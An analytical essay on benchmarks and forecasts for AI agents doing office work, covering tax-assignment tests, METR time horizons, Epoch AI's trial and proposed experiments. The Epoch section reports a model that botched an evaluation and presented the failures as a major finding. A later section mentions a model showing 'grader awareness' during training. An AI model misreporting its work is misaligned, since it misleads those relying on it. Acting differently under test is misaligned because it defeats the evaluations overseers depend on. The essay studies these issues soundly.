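Surge AI, which also sells training data, built a test around problems that clients don't know to ask about. Its paper *DAYJOB* (2026) describes 50 tax assignments with 1,789 files, incomplete instructions and conflicting records. In one, a client called Anna, who moved out of her flat in August 2024, asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. Americans can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if they have lived in a home for at least two of the five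 years before they sell it. An agent correctly concluded that both dates would qualify, but didn't mention that Anna would lose the exclusion if the sale was delayed past the end of August 2027.

To pass an attempt on the benchmark, an agent has to earn at least 95% of the points in the rubric. Surge AI reports on the benchmark's leaderboard that the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% and GPT-6 Astra 4.8%.

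A threshold that high can make steady, fairly good work look terrible. Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria, so an agent needs to meet at least 19 of them, and its chance of meeting each one is the same and independent of the others.

| Average share of criteria met | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 80% | 7% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 98% | 94% |

If the criteria were independent and equally hard, an agent that met a little over 80% of them would pass about as often as Sonnet 5.5 did, and pass rates could rise very quickly as models went from meeting 80% to 95%. Real criteria aren't independent or equally hard. If the last few all require an agent to notice something the client didn't mention, models might get stuck just below the threshold.

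A strict threshold is reasonable for tax work, because an adviser could get 90% of the rubric right and still lose Anna the exclusion. Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that models still need its data, but the missed deadline is a good example of what clients pay professionals to notice.

### METR's time horizons

METR tests how long a task AI can complete, using times from skilled people. Researchers run a model on the tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

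p(t) = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and σ is the same function as in the reward model's loss. The model's 50% time horizon is h, because when t equals h, the logarithm is zero and σ gives 0.5. The constant β determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and β is 0.6. The curve then gives the following lengths:

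| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 76 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes |

The 80% horizon in this example is a fifth of the 50% horizon, roughly the ratio METR found in its original 2025 study. Few employers would be satisfied with an assistant that failed at half its assignments, so the 80% horizon is a better guide to the work they could hand over. For invoices or contracts, even an 80% success rate would be too low.

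Long time horizons are also difficult to measure. METR expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of them were expected to take people eight hours or more, so METR treats estimates above about 16 hours as unreliable. If a model completes seven out of ten very long tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. If it completes nearly all the tasks, METR can't tell at what length its success rate would fall to 50%. Adding or removing a few hard tasks could change the estimate by many hours.

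METR could solve this by writing more long tasks, but each one is expensive because skilled people have to spend days doing it. Its existing tasks are also mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, where a program can score the result. When OpenAI and Google measured their agents on internal work, they found much shorter time horizons than benchmark scores implied.

The Center for AI Safety found that time horizons don't work for the RLI. Time horizons rely on models failing more often on tasks that take people longer, but on the RLI's freelance projects, models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with the length of the human work. Models can take minutes to finish some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music or testing a fast video game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

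Length is a reasonable measure of difficulty within one field, because a longer programming task, for example, usually has more steps that can go wrong. But the skills a job requires seem to matter more than its length when comparing different kinds of work, so a horizon of 16 hours on METR's tasks doesn't mean that an AI can do any two days of office work. The relationship between project length and success on the RLI might look different once models succeed more often, since the Center for AI Safety examined models that failed at most projects of every length.

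### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on the work its own staff do. In one trial, a researcher gave AI systems three tasks from the job, and they failed all three. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger attempt that October.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models each did 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the context a new hire would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

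Staff at Epoch AI wrote rubrics based on what they would expect from a colleague. A score of 100% would mean they could safely leave the task to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65%. Hong and colleagues say that if a person had submitted the work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for changes on every task.

They also warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have scored their points on the easier parts. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into useful experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models, but it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about what the models could do.

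That mistake is worse than a missing paragraph because it would have misled a reader who trusted the report. Someone could have found the error only by checking how GPT-6 Astra ran the experiment. The graphic design failures were easier to spot. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a chart cluttered with far too much information, whereas the human designer made a simple one.

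Models did best at coding and data analysis, where the task was clear. They did worse when they had to infer a pattern from examples or decide what was important. Other studies show a similar contrast between improving a number and producing something that experts consider worthwhile.

In Hong's November test, the newly released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra still fell short of the standard for employees. This is strong evidence that AI isn't ready to replace a researcher at a small institute, but weaker evidence about routine office work, since Epoch AI's tasks involve much more research and design than those of an ordinary accounts department.

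The test is also harder than an ordinary job because it allows only one attempt and no help. A new employee can ask questions, show a colleague a rough draft and fix it the next day. Managers often send back competent work for changes. It would help to know how human applicants would score under the same conditions, because some who would make good employees might fail too.

Epoch AI also removes tasks as AI learns to do them. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate this step. Removing such tasks is sensible for a test of what remains difficult, but the average score then understates how much AI can do. If models scored 95% on the chart task and 65% on the other 11, including the chart task would raise the average from 65% to 67.5%. As Epoch AI removes more tasks, the score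 could stay low even while its staff hand over more of their work to AI.

### Why the results differ

The tests give AI very different starting points and count different things as success:

| Test | What the AI receives | What counts as success | Best score described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Full instructions and files | At least as good as a professional | 83.0% of comparisons |
| RLI | A client's brief and files | At least as good as a professional, and acceptable to a client | 41.3% of projects |
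| APEX-Agents | A simulated company's files and tools | Every rubric criterion | 24.0% of tasks |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Messy records and incomplete instructions | At least 95% of the rubric | 10.8% of attempts |
| Epoch AI, October | A new hire's context | 100% of the rubric | 65% of rubric items, on average |

The scores come from different models and dates, so they don't show how much harder one test is than another. It is fairer to compare one model's scores across the tests. GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% on the RLI and 4.8% on the tax assignments, and earned 65% of the available points at Epoch AI. The Epoch AI score looks much higher only because it includes partial credit.

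Much of the disagreement between headlines about Fable 5.2 comes from how researchers report results. Anthropic reported the share of freelance projects that Fable 5.2 did well enough, whereas Hong asked whether it met a standard for doing the work unaided. If someone asked whether Fable 5.2 could replace the freelancers on the RLI, the answer would also be no, because it failed 59% of the projects. A model that fell short of Epoch AI's standard could still do some of the individual tasks well.

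Clear instructions help AI a lot. In GDPval's tasks, an expert has already decided what the client needs and which files matter, so the model can start on the part that AI does best. The agent that advised Anna answered her question correctly but missed the deadline she didn't know to ask about. An office that writes detailed instructions for everything might get results closer to GDPval's, but people would have to do the work of writing those instructions.

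The type of file matters as well. GDPval includes many documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which an agent can create by writing code. Many of the RLI's freelance projects need video or 3D modelling programs, which an agent may have to operate through the screen. Agents are getting better at this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but each task took roughly 40 minutes. The RLI probably understates how well AI can do an accountant's or a lawyer's work, because that work involves little animation.

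Missing context is a different problem from unclear instructions. A request can be clear to everyone in a company and still mean little to an outsider. "Use the same format as last quarter" is enough for an analyst who worked on last quarter's report. Epoch AI gave models some of this background, but it couldn't give them months of conversations with colleagues. Artificial Analysis tried to include more of it in a newer test, AA-Briefcase. Its tasks build on one another from week to week, draw on shared information about a company, and end in products such as financial models and board presentations. Tests like this could show whether Amodei is right to expect that an agent given the whole history can make up for not having been there.

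The cost of a failure also determines how good AI has to be before a company can use it. Suppose a professional lets an AI try a task first, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

r + (1 − p) × H

where r is the time it takes to check the work, H is the time the professional would have needed without AI, and p is the chance that the AI's work is acceptable. Patwardhan and colleagues studied a similar procedure, in which the professional can let the model try several times before taking over. For a seven-hour task with an hour of checking and a 48% success rate, the expected time is about 4.6 hours, so AI saves a third of the professional's time even though it fails more often than not. With a 10% success rate, the task would take 7.3 hours, and it would be quicker not to use AI.

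A model can therefore save a lot of work long before it meets the standard for working alone. Hong and colleagues think this standard helps explain why AI's economic effects have lagged behind its benchmark scores, because somebody still has to find and correct each mistake.

The formula assumes that the professional notices when the AI has failed, but omissions from a report are hard to notice. Suppose AI saves a tax adviser $200 on each case, but in one case out of 50 it misses something the adviser would have caught, which costs the client $15,000. These mistakes cost an average of $300 per case, more than AI saves. The same error rate would hardly matter in captions for a company newsletter.

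## Tests that would tell the positions apart

An agent that fails a tax assignment may have had too little practice at tax work, too little time with the client, or no chance to ask a question. A benchmark score rarely shows which, so supporters of every position can explain the same result. To tell the positions apart, researchers have to change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Five tests would do this.

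### Freeze the model

In one test, a lab would stop training a model while companies spent two years building tools, notes and workflows around it. Researchers would measure how many working hours the model saves, minus the time people spend checking its work. They would need a fixed list of tasks, because workers would otherwise move on to whatever the model can't do. The list could follow Epoch AI's proposal to pick tasks that people regularly do at work and keep retesting AI on them.

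If organisations set the limit, the savings should keep growing for the full two years. If AI has to learn on the job, the savings should stall early, well short of covering most jobs (Patel guessed less than 25% of white-collar employment). Bricken's five-year claim seems to be about this test, but it assumes only that algorithms stop improving, while labs can keep training on new data. Testing that claim would require a second group of companies, using a model that the lab keeps training with unchanged algorithms.

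The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports small experiments in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of a set of programming problems, depending on the harness. Replacing an older Claude model with Opus 4 in one harness brought a similar gain, from 49.0% to 73.2%. For Opus 4 and 4.5, scores differed by only about four points across harnesses. Better models may need less help from the harness, or the remaining problems may have been too hard for any harness to make a difference.

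*ReCreate* (2026) compares five harnesses for one model. The model solved 147 problems with the best harness and 184 with at least one of the five. This difference suggests companies could gain a lot by improving their tools, though some of the extra 37 successes may be luck, because the model had five attempts at each problem.

Companies would also have to build their tools without newer AI. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini got better at questions about other people's beliefs with a harness it had built for itself, and better still with one built by a stronger model. If companies used stronger models to build their tools, the test would partly measure those models. Any group of companies could run the test on a model whose weights they can download, though few would want to turn down better models for two years.

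### Leave out an occupation

A lab trains two models with the same design, pretraining and amount of RL. One practises 50 occupations. The other never practises insurance claims and spends the compute on the remaining 49. Both then take a test of claims work. Let S₀ be the score before RL, S₁ the score after practising the other 49 occupations, and S₂ the score after practising all 50. The share of the benefit that carries over is

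T = (S₁ − S₀) / (S₂ − S₀)

If the scores are 30, 62 and 70, T is 0.8. If S₁ is 34 instead of 62, T is 0.1. The lab then trains the model that had no training on claims work until it catches up with the other model, and records the cost. The lab could repeat the test with ten occupations instead of 49 to see whether new occupations become cheaper to teach as the model learns more of them.

Amodei's argument predicts a high T and falling costs. The argument for teaching each occupation directly can hold even if T is near zero, as long as the cost stays affordable. Forethought's argument implies a low T until AI discovers a better learning algorithm. Patel would expect both models to struggle with one insurer's habits, and Narayanan would expect both to do worse at a real insurer than in a simulation.

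The experiments by Cheng, Hao and colleagues on six fields of checkable problems come close to this test on a small scale. Only a lab could run the full version, because outsiders don't know which tasks a leading model was trained on. Even a lab would find it hard to exclude an occupation completely. A model trained to investigate fraud would already have some of a claims handler's skills, so the lab would have to leave out related work too.

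### Publish the forecast first

Before a large training run, a lab uses smaller runs to predict how the new model will score on office work. It publishes the forecast, then keeps the training recipe, harness and test the same. Researchers compare the forecast's error with the error from simply extending the trend of earlier models. If the trend predicts 49%, the lab predicts 56% and the model scores 55%, the small runs provided useful information beyond the trend.

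OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 and the work of Krajewski and colleagues come close to this test, but both used problems with definite answers. If improvement at office work is as regular as Amodei believes, forecasts should also be accurate for work that experts have to judge. Patel could accept that forecasts are accurate for day-long tasks and still expect them to be little help in predicting how an agent will perform in its sixth month in a job. Kapoor and colleagues could accept that scores can be forecast accurately, but not that companies' use of the model can be. If AI starts to find better algorithms while a new model is being developed, the forecast should be too low.

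An accurate forecast would show that gains are predictable, but they could still depend on expert work, because a lab can predict the effect of work it plans to buy. Although only labs have the small training runs needed to make the forecast, an outside evaluator could write the test and keep a copy of the forecast, so that the lab couldn't publish only its successes.

### Hire an agent alongside a person

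In one test, an AI agent and a new employee would do the same job for six months, with the same files, manager and feedback. Judges would score their work without knowing who did it, and the manager would record the time spent correcting each of them. Their rate of improvement matters more than their initial performance. Comparing the agent with a second one, whose notes the manager erases every week, would show how much the first agent's performance depends on experience.

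Patel (2025) describes a similar standard in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. Six months after he hires an AI video editor, it should understand his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would. He expects today's agents to fall behind the employee. Amodei's argument implies that an agent could keep pace by reading more of the company's records.

Published comparisons are much shorter. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) simulates the start of a job. The best model tested had a success rate of 35%, but that doesn't show how well it would do in the sixth month. For *Learn2Play Bench*, between 21 and 30 students played each of several unfamiliar games. After a worse round, people set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. However, the figure for people covers only the top three players in each game, so it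 probably exaggerates the typical person's lead. In two of the games, an agent using Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best student. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found that groups of people improved over repeated games, while groups of language models mostly stayed level or got worse over ten games.

Agents can learn something over a day. *EdgeBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks, with 12 hours for each. The model scored 43.0 when it worked continuously and kept its files and feedback, but 36.1 when it spent the same time on repeated fresh starts, so luck from repeated attempts doesn't explain the whole improvement.

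Researchers could use *Continual Learning Exam* for a test that is closer to a real job. Each sequence has five assignments, and researchers can start an agent at any of them and supply the files from the earlier ones. They could compare how an agent that has done the first three assignments and a newcomer given the same files do on the fourth.

Any company could run the new-hire test, but it would need dozens of pairs because new employees vary widely. It would also have to give the agent the access and authority the job requires, or Narayanan could reasonably blame the organisation for a poor result.

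### Take away the experts

A lab could train two models with equal compute. It would train one in environments built by professionals, and the other on a larger amount of material, all of which software can produce, such as copies of existing programs. The lab would then test both on new office tasks written by professionals who had no part in the training.

If skills carry over as broadly as Amodei expects, the model without expert material should lose little performance. Mechanize's argument implies a large loss outside programming, and Millidge would also expect a large loss. Greenblatt's view that labs could manage with much less paid data work suggests a moderate loss. Forethought would expect the loss to shrink as AI gets better at making its own material.

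The comparison Patel funded between old and new pretraining text has a similar design. Patel estimates that the computing cost between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000, so a university could afford a small version with RL environments. Only an AI lab could test a leading model, and it would have to use a large training run on a model it expects to be worse.

### What each position predicts

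| Test | Present methods are enough | AI must learn on the job | Organisations set the limit | AI research comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Large gains if the lab can keep training with the same algorithms | Gains stall early | Gains continue as companies reorganise | Gains stall without a better algorithm |
| Unseen occupation | Amodei: skill carries over and costs fall. Mechanize: little need carry over | Both models struggle with one employer's habits | Both do worse in a real company | Little carries over until AI finds a better algorithm |
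| Advance prediction | Accurate for office work | Accurate for short tasks only | Accurate for scores, not for use | Too low once AI speeds up research |
| New hire | Agent keeps pace | Employee overtakes agent | Result depends on the agent's access and authority | Employee overtakes today's agents |
| Removed human input | Amodei: small loss. Mechanize: large loss outside programming | Large loss | No clear prediction | Loss shrinks as AI makes better material |

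### What can spoil a test

A change of harness can be mistaken for a change in the model. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a preregistered experiment in which the harness changed a model's score by up to 28 percentage points, and a comparison in which changing the harness changed how models ranked. The harness can also change how a model solves problems. According to *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 took its answer from the text output of unmodified code in 41% of cases with one harness but 21% with another.

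Budgets cause a similar problem. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. A spending limit would favour the first harness even if both performed equally well without one. Researchers therefore have to fix the harness and the budget together, or repeat the test with several combinations.

Graders can also fail. In the same benchmark, two harnesses used a different version of a program than the grader did, and the grader crashed in 13 trials after agents rebuilt part of the software. An AI grader might also change during a two-year test if its developer updates it. Researchers can use one version throughout, but they still need people to grade a sample, because AI graders passed far too much of the newer models' work on the Remote Labor Index.

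If test tasks leak into the training data, a model can score well because it has practiced them, not because it has general skill. This may have happened with GDPval's public tasks. The unseen-occupation test is the most vulnerable because it depends on keeping an occupation out of training, and one batch of claims exercises from a data supplier would break that condition. Researchers should write the test after training ends and keep it private.

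A model may also detect that it is being tested. Anthropic found growing "grader awareness" in Claude Mythos 5 during training. An agent that detected a new-hire trial might check its work more carefully than usual, and so might the employee. The company could reduce this problem by having judges mark ordinary assignments from randomly chosen weeks, without telling the agent or the employee which weeks were chosen.

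### Forecasts with dates

Dated forecasts can separate people who expect AI to take many years to learn on the job from people who expect automated researchers to solve the problem soon, which none of the five tests does cleanly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave the AI Futures Project's forecasts on 10 November, using two thresholds. A lab has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather have only its AIs than only the best human researchers. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

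The indirect route depends on how much time passes between the two thresholds. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's report on Anthropic, the main evidence for the new forecasts, concerns only AI research. It can't show how soon AI would master other work. A gap of a year or less between the thresholds would make Forethought's argument look much stronger, and a gap of several years would do the same for Reed's.

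Other forecasters disagree about speed and thresholds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he would be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the median forecast of Mechanize's Ege Erdil for full automation is 2040, but that Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store in 2027.

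| Forecaster | Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
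| Erdil, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Alexander, June 2026 | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 |
| Patel, June 2025 | AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish | 50% by 2028 |

The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a slowdown would make them impossible to score. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a lab would rather keep its AIs or its researchers. Patel's tax forecast is easier to check. The agent has to collect receipts from different websites, email people for missing invoices and file the form, and do all this as well as a competent manager could in a week.

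Patel reports that Douglas and Bricken expected agents to handle someone's taxes in this way by the end of 2026. Less than a month is left, and they will probably be wrong. Even the best models fail most of Surge AI's tax assignments, though these test giving advice more than collecting receipts.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten have discussed betting on whether AI will take over half of knowledge-work positions. One reader wanted the count to include new positions that arise by 2030. Such a bet would be easier to settle than one about what AI could do, but slow adoption could keep AI from taking over half of the positions even if it were capable enough.

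### How earlier forecasts fared

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes an intelligence explosion in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's own median forecast had already moved to 2028, and the scenario was closer to an "80th percentile fast" case. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. For example, the scenario predicted that the best model would score 85% on a programming benchmark by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%.

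The result depends on the choice of measures. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown on a graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. The horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the underlying model. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast.

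The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder", an AI that a lab would value more than all its human software engineers, was late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, turned to coding speed-up and revenue, which they considered better guides than METR's time horizons because nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would have.

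Even their most aggressive model that month gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. They now think it is, but this large change in the forecast is based on an uncertain estimate. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is twice as fast, with about 80% of the speed-up due to AI. On a logarithmic scale, that makes AI's contribution a factor of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7. But METR wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which would put AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4.

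Most other forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026 (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but AI did so in less than two years. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

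The biggest surprises were in revenue and in mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the answer. In December 2025, Patel predicted that by 2030 AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars without having automated all knowledge work. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 billion. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.
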